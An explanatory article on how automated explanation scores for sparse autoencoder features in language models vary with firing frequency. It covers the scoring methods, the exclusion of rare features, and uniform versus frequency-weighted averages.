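# How automated explanation scores of sparse autoencoder features vary with firing frequency

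## What are dictionary features, and how are their explanations scored?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts, called features, that a person can recognise. One feature might respond to the names of bridges, another to the dates in news reports. Large autoencoders have millions of features, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers use language models instead. An explainer model writes a short description of a feature from examples of text on which it responds, and a scorer model then uses the description to predict where the feature responds in other text. The feature's explanation score measures how good those predictions are.

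Researchers use average scores to compare autoencoders and individual scores to pick features for closer study. Both uses assume that a score reflects how understandable a feature is. But some features respond at least a million times as often as others, and a feature that responds once in a hundred thousand words gives the explainer and the scorer far fewer examples than one that responds in every sentence.

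### What a feature is

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer of the model every token has its own list of numbers, the activations. Single positions in that list, the neurons, usually respond to several unrelated kinds of text, which makes them hard to describe. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses the whole list. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for autoencoders, write the basic design in two lines, where x is the list of activations:

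h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

The encoder matrix W_E and bias b_E turn x into a much longer list h, and ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. The decoder matrix W_D and bias b_D then turn h into x̂, an approximate copy of x. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, the squared error of the copy plus a penalty on the summed size of the entries of h. The penalty drives nearly all of those entries to zero on any given token. Some newer designs get the same effect by keeping only the k largest entries.

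Each entry of h is one feature, which many papers call a "latent". The matching column of W_D is the direction the feature contributes to the copy. Together these directions form the dictionary, and the number of features is the dictionary width. Dictionary learning is an older name for this kind of decomposition. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were non-zero on a token. One feature in the widest dictionary takes its largest values almost exclusively on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

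### How often a feature fires

A feature fires on a token when its value on that token is above zero, and its firing frequency is the share of tokens in a body of text on which it fires. The average firing frequency across a dictionary is the average number of features active per token divided by the dictionary width. If the number of active features stays the same, a wider dictionary therefore has rarer features on average. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) uses dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 9B that have 32 to 69 active features per token at a width of 16,384, depending on the layer, and 30 to 66 at a width of 131,072. The average feature fires on between 1 in 510 and 1 in 240 tokens in the narrow dictionaries, and between 1 in 4,400 and 1 in 2,000 in the wide ones.

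The average hides most of the spread. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports firing rates over 10 million tokens for dictionaries trained on a very small language model, and the rates cover many orders of magnitude. In one dictionary the commonest feature fired on more than half of all tokens. Paulo and colleagues also sampled 10 million tokens, which is roughly ninety novels' worth of English, while Karvonen and colleagues sampled 2 million. The number of times a feature can be expected to turn up in samples of those sizes falls off quickly:

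| Firing frequency | Expected firings in 10 million tokens | Expected firings in 2 million tokens | Largest possible share of 32-token snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 3.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.32% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 20 | 0.032% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 2 | 0.0032% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.00032% |

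Features in the top row are dense features, which fire on about a tenth of tokens or more. A feature is rare if it is expected to fire too few times in the sample for the usual scoring. A common cutoff is 200 firings in 10 million tokens, or 1 token in 50,000.

Some papers measure frequency by context instead of by token, as the share of text snippets in which a feature fires at least once. If a feature fires on a share p of tokens and each snippet is L tokens long, the share of snippets is between p and L times p. It is near the low end when the firings cluster, as they do for a feature that fires on every token of a web address, and near the high end when they are spread out, as they would be for a feature that fires on a particular rare word. A feature that fires on 1 token in 1,000 could therefore appear in 0.1% to 3.2% of 32-token snippets and in up to about a quarter of 256-token snippets,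 so a context frequency is hard to interpret without the context length.

### From text to a written explanation

Many later studies adapt the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues. They ran 10 million tokens sampled from the public RedPajama-v2 collection through the language model in batches of 256 and recorded where each feature fired and how strongly. For each feature, they then gave the explainer, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which the feature fires. Delimiters marked the firing tokens, and a list after each snippet gave their strengths. They instructed the explainer to return one concise description.

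The choice of which 40 snippets the explainer reads affects the explanation and its score. Paulo and colleagues compared using only the strongest examples with sampling across the whole range of strengths. For one feature, the strongest examples led to a description about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, which scored 0.74 in detection. The wider sample led to a description that also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and it scored 0.93. For a feature about food, the strongest examples gave a clear description that scored 0.89, while the wider sample gave a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54. Over many features, the wider samples did slightly better.

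Scoring uses 200 other snippets. The feature fires on 100 of them, ten from each tenth of its strength range, and does not fire on the rest. The scorer, again Llama 3.1 70B, reads five at a time in shuffled order and returns a one or a zero for each. Explaining and scoring together require 140 activating snippets per feature, more than a very rare feature has. The benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues requires fewer. It tests each description on 14 sequences (ten random, two with the strongest firings, and two sampled in proportion to firing strength) and reports the scorer's accuracy.

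### Three scores for one invented feature

Suppose a feature fires on *knots* as a unit of speed, as in "with the wind astern the schooner was making twelve knots by dawn". Suppose too that the explainer happened to read mostly nautical snippets and wrote the explanation "text about ships and sailing".

In detection, the scorer reads a whole snippet with nothing marked and judges whether the feature fires anywhere in it. It correctly accepts the schooner sentence and rejects a line from a recipe. It wrongly rejects "Gusts of forty knots grounded the flights" because the description left out weather and aircraft, and it wrongly accepts a snippet about a museum buying an old schooner, where the feature does not fire. The usual summary is balanced accuracy, the mean of the rates of correct answers on activating and non-activating snippets. If the scorer accepts 85 of the 100 activating snippets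 and wrongly accepts 3 of the 100 others, its balanced accuracy is (0.85 + 0.97) / 2 = 0.91. Guessing gives 0.5.

In fuzzing, each snippet has certain tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the description fits those tokens. It accepts *knots* in the schooner sentence and rejects *flour* in the recipe, so the score is much the same as in detection. The result changes if the wrong marks are in sentences on which the feature does fire. If *schooner* is wrongly marked, the scorer will accept it, because it fits "ships and sailing" just as well as *knots* does. Implementations differ in where they put the wrong marks. In the July 2024 blog post that preceded the pipeline paper, the research group EleutherAI put them in activating snippets, two for every five correct ones, and found that scorers failed almost completely to catch them. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026)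 formally defines the wrong items as snippets on which the feature does not fire.

Chen also showed that the way the items are built can reveal the answer without the description. Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features with their descriptions and scores, crops most of its activating snippets to centre the strongest token. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the description and the text and answers yes whenever the centre token is marked. On stored fuzzing runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language-model scorers. The site does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the pipeline's code. If the wrong marks fall at random positions, the rule's accuracy drops to 0.880. There is little evidence that the language models used this shortcut, since they rarely gave the rule's answer on the few items where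 it was wrong (16 per scorer). Still, a fuzzing score in the 0.8s does not by itself prove that the scorer relied on the description.

Simulation is the oldest of the three. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced it at OpenAI for single neurons. The scorer predicts from the description how strongly the feature fires on every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions s and the true values a, pooled over all tokens of all snippets:

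r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(s − s̄)² )

If each word of the schooner sentence is one token, the true values might be 8 on *knots* and 0 on the other eleven words. A scorer working from the description "ships and sailing" might predict 8 on *astern*, *schooner* and *knots* and 0 elsewhere, which gives a correlation of 0.52. If the description were "the word *knots* as a unit of speed", the correlation could reach 1.

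Simulation, fuzzing and detection scores are not comparable. Guessing scores about 0 in simulation and 0.5 in fuzzing and detection. With Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer, Paulo and colleagues got median scores of 0.76 in fuzzing, 0.74 in detection and 0.29 in simulation. Papers also compute detection scores differently. Some report balanced accuracy, and others report plain accuracy, an F1 score or the area under a ROC curve.

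### Why the scores disagree

A description gets a good detection score if it identifies the right kind of text. To get a good simulation score, it must also identify the tokens on which the feature fires and, to a lesser extent, how strongly it fires on them. Fuzzing falls between the two because the scorer has to consider particular tokens, but they are already marked.

The correlations fit this account. Paulo and colleagues used every method to score the same 800 explanations, drawn from four layers of a 131,072-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. The Spearman rank correlation is 1 when two scores put the explanations in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. It was 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation and 0.73 between fuzzing and detection, but only 0.44 between detection and simulation.

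Individual features show larger gaps. One described as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.9 in fuzzing and 0.43 in detection. In fuzzing, the scorer saw the marked verb and could confirm that it fit the description. In detection, the scorer could not use the description to distinguish between sentences, because almost any English sentence contains such a verb. A feature for web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 in fuzzing and 0.19 in simulation, because recognising a marked address is easier than predicting which pieces of it make the feature fire.

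Part of the disagreement comes from the model that does the scoring. When Paulo and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator on 100 features, the correlation of simulation with detection rose from 0.31 to 0.38, and with fuzzing from 0.69 to 0.75. Most of the disagreement between detection and simulation remained.

Simulation scoring can also miss explanations that are too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" also covers every other "stop", but if the feature fires on most of the test snippets, the simulator can mark every "stop" and still correlate well. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found such errors in the explanations that Bills and colleagues had published. Among the top 0.6% of neurons by GPT-4's own assessment, the explanations had a precision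 of 0.64 in predicting when the neuron is active, so roughly a third of the predicted activations did not occur.

On 81 explanations that people rated by hand, fuzzing agreed best with the ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59), but this does not settle which score to prefer. A trend with firing frequency may therefore appear in one score and not in another without either measurement being wrong.

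Scores for single features are also noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored the same features, about 250 per experiment, with new random draws of activating examples. They report the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features, and count anything under 0.5 as poor. On the small model Pythia-160M it was 0.35 for fuzzing, 0.18 for detection and about zero for simulation, though average scores barely changed between draws. Their text sample was small, 320,000 tokens, and larger samples may give more stable scores. But noise of that size would make any real link between a feature's score and its firing frequency look weaker than it is, so comparing averages over many features is safer than plotting individual ones.

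### Activation strength is not firing frequency

Activation strength is a feature's value on a token where it fires. It has no fixed relation to how many tokens the feature fires on. For example, a feature for one obscure chemical might fire on only a dozen of 10 million tokens, but strongly each time.

Many papers plot scores against activation strength, usually by sorting a feature's activating snippets from weakest to strongest, cutting them into ten equal groups (deciles), scoring each group and averaging over features. Paulo and colleagues found lower fuzzing and detection accuracy in the weak deciles. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, found the same with intruder detection, a test that needs no description: a model sees five snippets and must pick the one on which the feature does not fire. Accuracy was up to 20% higher in the strongest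 decile than in the weakest. Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge feature is an example of this loss, as it fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and on monuments elsewhere.

Scores by activation-strength decile don't show how well rare features are explained, because every feature has a weakest decile, including one that fires on every other token. In 10 million tokens, the top decile of a feature that fires on 1 token in 100 holds 10,000 firings, and that of a feature that fires on 1 in 100,000 holds 10, yet on a decile plot both contribute to the same point on the horizontal axis. "Low-activating examples" sounds much like "rarely active features", so a reader who sees lower scores at the left of such a plot can easily conclude that rare features score badly. The plot would look the same if they scored well. Separating the effects of frequency and strength requires sorting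 on both. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did this by binning the features of a protein-structure model by firing frequency and testing each one in every strength decile that had examples.

If rarer features do score lower, there are two possible reasons. They may be harder to explain, because they respond to something too narrow or context-dependent to describe in one sentence, or because they have no clear meaning. Or they may be as easy to explain as common features, but the procedures collect too little text for an explainer to find the pattern and a scorer to test it. A feature that fires on 1 token in a million fires only about ten times in 10 million tokens, but the pipeline calls for 140 activating snippets.

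## Which rare features are never scored?

Most studies exclude the rarest features before scoring. An explainer needs examples to describe a feature, so researchers set a minimum number of examples or firings and leave out features below it. The published average score covers only the remaining features. Depending on the dictionary and the text, the minimum can exclude a few per cent of features or nearly 90 per cent.

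### How much text a rare feature needs

A feature with firing frequency f is expected to fire n = f × T times in T tokens, so collecting n firings takes T = n / f tokens on average. Collecting 200 firings takes 20 million tokens for a feature that fires on 1 token in 100,000. For a feature that fires on 1 in 10 million, it takes 2 billion tokens, which is 200 times the sample that Paulo and colleagues used, and the language model has to process all of them.

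If each firing were independent of the others, the number of firings would follow a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none would be e^(−fT), where fT is the expected count. A feature with one expected firing would have a 37% chance of not firing at all, and a feature with three expected firings would have a 5% chance. So a feature that never fires in 10 million tokens probably has a frequency below about 3 in 10 million on that kind of text, but that sample isn't enough to tell whether it fires once in 10 million tokens or never.

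Chance also affects which features meet a minimum number of firings. Suppose a study requires 15. A feature with 12 expected firings qualifies about 23% of the time, and one with 20 expected firings falls short about 10% of the time. If the researchers then estimate frequency from the same sample, the rare features that qualified by luck will look more common than they are.

Real firings are not independent, because text about one subject comes in long stretches. He, Shu and colleagues shuffled the activations before training the 256 dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B described in *Llama Scope* (2024), because activations from one document tend to be highly correlated. For example, a feature that fires on one uncommon surname might fire 60 times in a single biography and 40 times across three other web pages. Those 100 firings come from only four documents, and the explainer could easily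 describe the subject of the biography instead of the name.

A count of firings therefore overstates the evidence when the firings are clustered. In an extreme case, a feature that fires on every token of certain passages can reach 200 firings in seven snippets of 32 tokens. Clustering also makes the absence of firings weaker evidence of how rarely a feature fires. A sample of ten million tokens contains about 39,000 contexts of 256 tokens. If a feature's subject appears in 1 context in 13,000, and the feature fires 20 times in each of those contexts, its expected number of firings in the sample is 60. But those firings come from an expected three contexts, so there is still a 5% chance that the feature never fires.

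Rare features could also score higher when the explainer's and scorer's snippets come from the same few documents, because a description of those documents will pass the test even if it misses what the feature responds to elsewhere. This is an inference from how the pipelines sample text, not a measured result.

### How many features fall short

In Paulo and colleagues' sample of 10 million tokens, an average of 30% of the features in each layer (about 39,000) fell short, firing no more than 200 times, in the Gemma 2 9B dictionaries with about 131,000 features. An average of 15% (about 20,000) never fired. The average feature in these dictionaries should fire between 2,300 and 5,000 times in that sample, so nearly a third of the features fire less than a tenth as often as the average. A minority of common features accounts for most of the firings.

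Most of the silent features were not dead. The sample used 256-token contexts from RedPajama-v2, while the dictionaries were trained on 1,024-token contexts. When the sample used 1,024-token contexts, the silent share fell from 15% to 5%. Some features presumably respond to things that appear only well into a document. Longer contexts make such features fire but do not make them easy to explain, because the explainer still receives 32-token snippets. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to describe long-range features poorly.

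Changing the text made an even larger difference. The "uncopyrighted" version of the Pile, a public text collection, is closer to the dictionaries' training data. On it, only 1% of features never fired, even with contexts of 256 tokens, and the share that fired fewer than 200 times halved to 15%. At least 14% of the dictionary, about 18,000 features per layer, therefore fired in the Pile but not in the RedPajama sample.

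Dictionary width also matters. On the RedPajama text, about 10% of features in the 16,000-feature dictionary fired fewer than 200 times, against 30% in the wider one. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the wider dictionary learned more features specific to its training data. Some of the gap would appear anyway, because the wider dictionary spreads a similar number of firings over eight times as many features. The average feature in the narrow dictionary should fire at least 19,500 times in 10 million tokens, so a feature must fire about a hundred times less often than average to fall under 200.

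A feature's firing frequency depends on the text it is measured on. van der Ben and colleagues looked for the same features in 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from each of four collections: the Pile, the cleaned web text of C4, Wikipedia, and source code from GitHub. Of 300 randomly chosen features for Pythia-160M, 258 fired in the Pile sample, 236 in C4, 223 in the code and 215 in Wikipedia. Only 190 fired in all four. Every feature that fired in any of the other samples also fired in the sample from the Pile, the dictionary's training data.

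A small sample can exclude most features. For their second model, Apertus-8B, van der Ben and colleagues had to draw 2,000 candidate features to find 244 that fired in the Pile sample. They describe the effect of the choice of collection as "a small selection bias", and it is fairly small among the features they kept. But they had already excluded nearly 90% of the Apertus candidates, which had no usable example in 320,000 tokens. Some of those features may have fired too weakly to count, since the filter depends on activation strength as well as frequency. A feature was considered active only if its strongest value passed a threshold (0.1 for Pythia, 100 for Apertus, whose activations are on a larger scale).

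### Two filters that look like one

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how reliably a feature fires on new text that resembles its known examples. To start from good examples, they sampled 2 million tokens and kept only features with at least 15 activating examples. They then shortened each example to the activating token with ten tokens on either side, and kept only features that still fired on at least 90% of their shortened examples.

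In the main text of their paper, Tian and colleagues report exclusion rates that seem to cover both filters. The rates average 35% for smaller dictionaries, with 4,000 to 65,000 features. For dictionaries from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for the Gemma 2 models, they range from 51% at a width of 65,000 to 79% at a width of 1 million. The appendix, however, attributes those percentages to the truncation check alone. Tian and colleagues collected text for 2,500 features per Gemma Scope dictionary, and between 2,278 and 2,438 of them, depending on the width, reached the truncation check. The rest presumably had too few examples to pass the 15-example rule.

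| Dictionary width | Features reaching the truncation check, of 2,500 | Lost before the check (inferred) | Share of the remainder failing the check | Lost in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 2,336 | 7% | 51% | 54% |
| 131,000 | 2,438 | 2% | 59% | 60% |
| 262,000 | 2,381 | 5% | 67% | 68% |
| 524,000 | 2,339 | 6% | 73% | 75% |
| 1 million | 2,278 | 9% | 79% | 81% |

A separate experiment gives a similar total. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features from one dictionary of 1 million, and the two filters removed 79% of them, leaving 2,061.

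Fewer than one in ten features seem to have failed for lack of examples, even in the widest dictionaries, so the 79% is not the share of features that are too rare to score. This is not very surprising, because the dictionary in the separate experiment has about 107 active features per token. Its average feature therefore fires on roughly 1 token in 10,000, or 200 times in 2 million tokens, far more than 15.

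The truncation check removes features for a different reason. In a left-to-right language model, a feature's value on a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The check cuts the text to ten preceding tokens, so features that need more context stop firing. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the check may favour simpler features. In Gemma Scope, the failure rate rises steadily with width, perhaps because wider dictionaries contain more features tied to a particular context. The counts do not show whether rare features fail more often than common ones of the same width.

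The share of features removed does not always rise with width. The smaller dictionaries came from SAEBench. For those trained on Pythia-160M, the check removed 21% of features at a width of 4,000, 58% at 16,000, and between 27% and 48% at 65,000, depending on the design. For those trained on Gemma 2 2B, it removed 20%, 29%, and between 25% and 50% at the same widths.

### Different minimums in different studies

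*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) used a much larger sample and a higher minimum. It compared dictionaries trained only on medical questions and answers with Gemma Scope. Features were scored on 49 million tokens of that medical text, with at least 250 examples required per feature and at most 1,000 features scored per dictionary. If the 1,000 are chosen at random, that limit doesn't change the mix of common and rare features, but the 250-example minimum does, because it excludes features that fire too rarely.

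The filter may also have affected O'Neill and colleagues' comparison. The Gemma Scope features they list as interpretable include ones for the word "often", for "get" and its variants, and for the articles "a" and "an", while their own dictionary has features for infectious mononucleosis and for hair cells in the ear. They argue that general training uses a dictionary's capacity on frequent, generic patterns, which may be right. But the filter also leaves the general dictionary with only the features that are common in medical text, and many of those will be for ordinary words. A general-purpose feature for suspension bridges, however clear its meaning, would be very unlikely to reach 250 examples in medical exam questions.

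An older practice was to exclude only features that hardly ever fire. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) judged 30 features by hand from each layer they studied. They called a feature dead if it did not fire on any of 100,000 tokens, and chose their 30 from the live features. Their finding that 80% of features in GPT-2 small were interpretable therefore means 80% of live features. Assuming that firings follow a Poisson distribution, this test would classify as dead 37% of the features that fire on 1 token in 100,000 and 90% of those that fire on 1 in a million.

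Some rare features are never scored because they disappeared during training. Kissane and colleagues trained the GPT-2 small dictionaries with resampling, which periodically resets features that fire extremely rarely so that they can learn something else. Lowering the minimum for scoring would not recover the original features.

The table gives the lowest firing frequency at which a feature would be expected to meet each requirement. The calculation counts every firing as a separate example, so a feature whose firings are clustered would need to fire more often than the listed frequency.

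| Study | Tokens sampled | Minimum | Lowest qualifying frequency | Expected firings of a 1-in-100,000 feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | 10 million | 140 snippets, to explain and score | 1 in 71,000 | 100 |
| Tian and colleagues | 2 million | 15 examples | 1 in 133,000 | 20 |
| O'Neill and colleagues | 49 million | 250 examples | 1 in 196,000 | 490 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | 320,000 | 1 sequence | 1 in 320,000 | 3 |
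| van der Ben and colleagues, stricter rule | 320,000 | 10 sequences | 1 in 32,000 | 3 |
| Kissane and colleagues | 100,000 | 1 firing | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |

A feature that fires on 1 token in 100,000 would be scored under the rules of O'Neill and colleagues, and usually under those of Tian and colleagues, but it would fire too rarely to be scored in the full pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, despite their larger sample. A filter's strictness depends on both the minimum number of examples and the number of tokens sampled, so 250 examples in 49 million tokens is an easier requirement than 15 in 2 million.

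The two rows for van der Ben and colleagues show the effect of changing the minimum within one study. They accepted features with as few as one activating sequence, so the explainer sometimes had fewer than the intended ten. When they strictly required ten, the number of features that fired in at least one of the four collections fell from 264 to 130 for Apertus and from 258 to 143 for Pythia. A lower minimum keeps more rare features but gives the explainer fewer examples, which alone may make the scores lower or noisier.

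### What the missing features do to an average

Treating the scored features as if they were the whole dictionary produces survivorship bias. If a study leaves out a share e of a dictionary's features and reports an average score s for the rest, the average for the whole dictionary is (1 − e)s + eu, where u is the average score the missing features would have had. Nobody has measured u, and its effect grows with e.

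Leaving rare features unscored is a particular problem for comparisons between dictionary widths. Paulo and colleagues, for example, report higher scores for dictionaries with more features, but their scoring excludes 10% of the features in the narrow dictionary and 30% in the wide one. Suppose, with invented scores, that the scored features average 0.75 in detection for the narrow dictionary and 0.77 for the wide one. If the missing features would score 0.5, no better than guessing, the full averages are 0.73 and 0.69, and the narrow dictionary comes out ahead. In this example, the order reverses whenever the missing features in both dictionaries would average less than 0.68. If they would score as well as the others, the published comparison stands.

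Filters can move averages by much more than the two hundredths in this example. Across the 112 SAEBench dictionaries, the truncation check alone raised the average sensitivity that Tian and colleagues measured from 0.83 to 0.98, although sensitivity is a different quantity from an explanation score and the check filters on context instead of frequency.

The same problem is easier to see in a plot of scores against firing frequency, because the curve stops where the minimum takes effect. With a minimum of 140 snippets from 10 million tokens, the plot has no points below a frequency of about 1 token in 71,000. A curve that is flat down to that point could fall steeply, stay flat or rise just below it, so extending it by eye assumes the relationship that the plot is supposed to show.

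The rarest features that do get scored are also unrepresentative. A feature whose firings are spread over many documents will supply 140 snippets sooner than one that fires equally often but in only a few documents. The low-frequency end of such a plot will therefore contain too many features for particular words, which appear in many documents, and too few for particular topics. If single-word features are easier to describe, as seems likely, the scores at that end will be higher than is typical for features that rare.

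Tian and colleagues required 15 examples of each feature, which they say biases their analysis towards common features and may miss important rare ones. To check that their results did not simply reflect wider dictionaries having rarer features, they reweighted the features so that every dictionary had the same effective distribution of frequencies. Reweighting can correct the balance between common and fairly rare features, but it cannot represent a range of frequencies in which no feature met the requirement.

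The simplest remedy is to report how many features a study left out and why. Van der Ben and colleagues propose a checklist for papers that use explanation scores. It includes the text collection and its size, the number of activating examples and how they were chosen, the number of random draws, the explainer model, and a measure of stability. A reader could use the first two items to estimate the lowest firing frequency a study covers, but the checklist omits the share of features below that frequency.

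## How do scores change with firing frequency in language models?

In the most direct measurement on a language model, explanation scores fell as firing frequency rose. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported this in a 2025 progress update, which plotted average explanation scores at different quantiles of firing frequency. Several other studies scored many more features but did not sort the scores by frequency, so most of the other evidence is indirect.

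### The DeepMind measurement

The update is a set of research notes that the team did not think suited a paper. Its main subject is whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful requests, and the frequency result is a by-product of work on a new way to train the autoencoders.

Smith and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on layer 20 of the chat model Gemma 2 9B IT, using instruction-tuning text. They compared four designs at a range of sparsity levels (average numbers of active features per token). TopK dictionaries keep a fixed number of the largest values on each token. JumpReLU dictionaries learn a threshold for each feature and set any value below it to zero. Gated dictionaries compute whether a feature fires separately from how strongly it fires. The fourth design was a JumpReLU dictionary with an extra penalty on features that fire often.

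The score combines elements of detection and simulation. The explainer read a feature's strongest examples, examples from each quantile of its activation range, and random text where it does not fire. The scorer then read unlabelled sequences of the same kinds and estimated, on a coarse scale, the feature's highest activation in each. The score is the Spearman rank correlation between these estimates and the true highest activations.

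The invented *knots* feature, with the description "text about ships and sailing", can serve as an example again. Its true levels might be 9 for the schooner sentence, 5 for the one about a ferry's top speed, 2 for the one about gusts of forty knots, and 0 for both the recipe and the museum's schooner. A scorer that relies on the description might estimate 8, 6, 0, 0 and 3, in the same order. The rank correlation is 0.76, because the scorer ranked the first two sentences correctly but rated the gusts sentence too low and the museum sentence too high.

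Smith and colleagues plotted the average score in each frequency quantile for the standard JumpReLU dictionaries and for the penalised ones. Scores tended to fall as frequency rose at every sparsity level, though the text of the update doesn't give a slope. The plots cover one layer of one model and two of the four designs, so they don't show how large the trend is elsewhere.

The trend probably does not come only from dense features, because there are so few of them. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024), which introduced JumpReLU dictionaries, reports that fewer than 0.06% of features fired on more than 10% of tokens in dictionaries of the same width for the base version of Gemma 2 9B. That is at most 78 features, while the most frequently firing tenth of such a dictionary contains about 13,000. Unless the quantile groups were very narrow, dense features could have had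 little effect on any group's average. The trend also appears in the penalised dictionaries, which have almost no dense features.

### Two averages of the same scores

A uniform average counts every feature once. Smith and colleagues argue that this hides the features that matter most in practice, because someone who runs a sentence through a model and looks at the active features will mostly see common ones. They recommend that researchers also report a frequency-weighted average. If feature i fires on a share fᵢ of tokens and has score sᵢ, the average is

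S_w = Σ fᵢsᵢ / Σ fᵢ

The denominator is the average number of active features per token. S_w is therefore the expected score of the feature behind a firing picked at random from the text, whereas the uniform average is the expected score of a feature picked at random from the dictionary.

Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical, deliberately bad dictionary that explains almost nothing about the model, yet nearly all of its features would get excellent scores. The model's activations have N dimensions and the dictionary has M features, with M much larger than N. Of these features, M − N each respond to one specific pair of adjacent tokens, which makes them very easy to describe. The other N features carry all the information needed to rebuild the activations and have no clear meaning.

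Gemma 2 9B has N = 3,584, so a dictionary of 131,072 features would have 127,488 left for token pairs. Each token completes one pair, so at most one pair feature fires per token, while the other 3,584 features might all fire on every token. Suppose they do, and that the pair features score 0.9 and the others 0.1. The average score is then 0.88 if features are weighted equally and 0.10 if they are weighted by firing frequency.

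A dictionary with an average of 50 active features per token is more realistic than one with thousands. Suppose 70 dense features each fire on 30% of tokens, for a total of 21 firings per token, and the remaining 131,002 features together add another 29. Suppose also that the dense features score 0.25 and the rest score 0.75.

| Invented dictionary | Dense features | Firings per token, dense | Firings per token, other | Score, dense | Score, other | Uniform average | Weighted average |
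|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token pairs plus dense remainder | 3,584 | 3,584 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary features plus a few dense ones | 70 | 21 | 29 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

In the second dictionary, 0.05% of the features lower the weighted average by 0.21 and leave the uniform average unchanged to two decimal places.

The difference between the averages also roughly measures how scores change with frequency. The weighted average minus the uniform average equals the covariance between frequency and score, divided by the mean frequency. So even when a paper doesn't plot score against frequency, a weighted average below the uniform one shows that the two are negatively correlated overall. But a few dense features can determine the sign of the covariance, as they do in the second dictionary, so the difference is weak evidence about whether a feature firing on 1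 token in 1,000 scores better than one firing on 1 in 100,000.

The weighted average gives almost no weight to rare features, which is the opposite of the uniform average's problem. In an average 131,000-feature dictionary, the roughly 39,000 features that Paulo and colleagues found too rare to score together fire at most 0.8 times per token, out of 30 to 66 firings in total. If all of them scored zero instead of 0.75, the weighted average would fall by no more than 0.02, but a uniform average over the whole dictionary would fall by more than 0.2. The weighted average would therefore tell someone almost nothing about a rare but important feature, such as one for a particular kind of deception.

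The weights also depend on the text. When Smith and colleagues scored dictionaries on chat data, features that fire often in chats counted for more. Dictionaries fine-tuned on chat transcripts had slightly better weighted scores than their earlier dictionaries for the chat model, which were not trained on real conversations. Scores were worse when the researchers first reset some features so that those features could learn something new. They suggest this is because the replacement features had less training than the ones they replaced. They also warn that scores of this kind are hard to interpret because they depend so heavily on the dataset.

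### A penalty on frequent features

The usual training penalty for JumpReLU dictionaries is proportional to the number of features active on each token, so its average over many tokens is proportional to the sum of all the firing frequencies. Smith and colleagues point out that the penalty therefore doesn't depend on how the firings are spread across features. One feature that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as fifty features that each fire on 1 token in 100. This does little to discourage a dense feature that helps to reconstruct the activations.

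Their alternative adds a term that grows with the square of the frequency. Up to the choice of constants, the penalty is

λ Σ (fᵢ + fᵢ² / f₀)

where f₀ is the frequency at which the squared term becomes as large as the ordinary one. They chose f₀ to suppress features that fire on more than about 10% of tokens. With f₀ = 0.1, fifty features at 1 in 100 cost 0.55λ in total and a single feature at 1 in 2 costs 3λ, although both cost 0.5λ under the usual penalty. Smith and colleagues kept the ordinary term because a purely squared penalty is too lenient on very rare features. For a fixed mean frequency, it amounts to minimising the variance of the frequencies, which would squeeze out rare features along with dense ones.

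The new penalty removed most dense features and left the rest of the frequency distribution much the same. Dictionaries trained with it reconstructed the activations slightly less accurately than standard JumpReLU dictionaries at the same sparsity, but still compared well with TopK and Gated dictionaries.

The effect on interpretability depended on how scores were averaged. Uniform averages showed no clear pattern, with Gated and TopK dictionaries slightly ahead and both kinds of JumpReLU slightly behind. On the weighted average, the penalised dictionaries tended to beat the standard JumpReLU ones, though Gated dictionaries seemed best when few features were active per token. Weighted averages fell in nearly all designs as the number of active features rose, but those of the penalised dictionaries began to rise again beyond a certain point. Smith and colleagues had no good explanation for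 this rise and did not investigate it.

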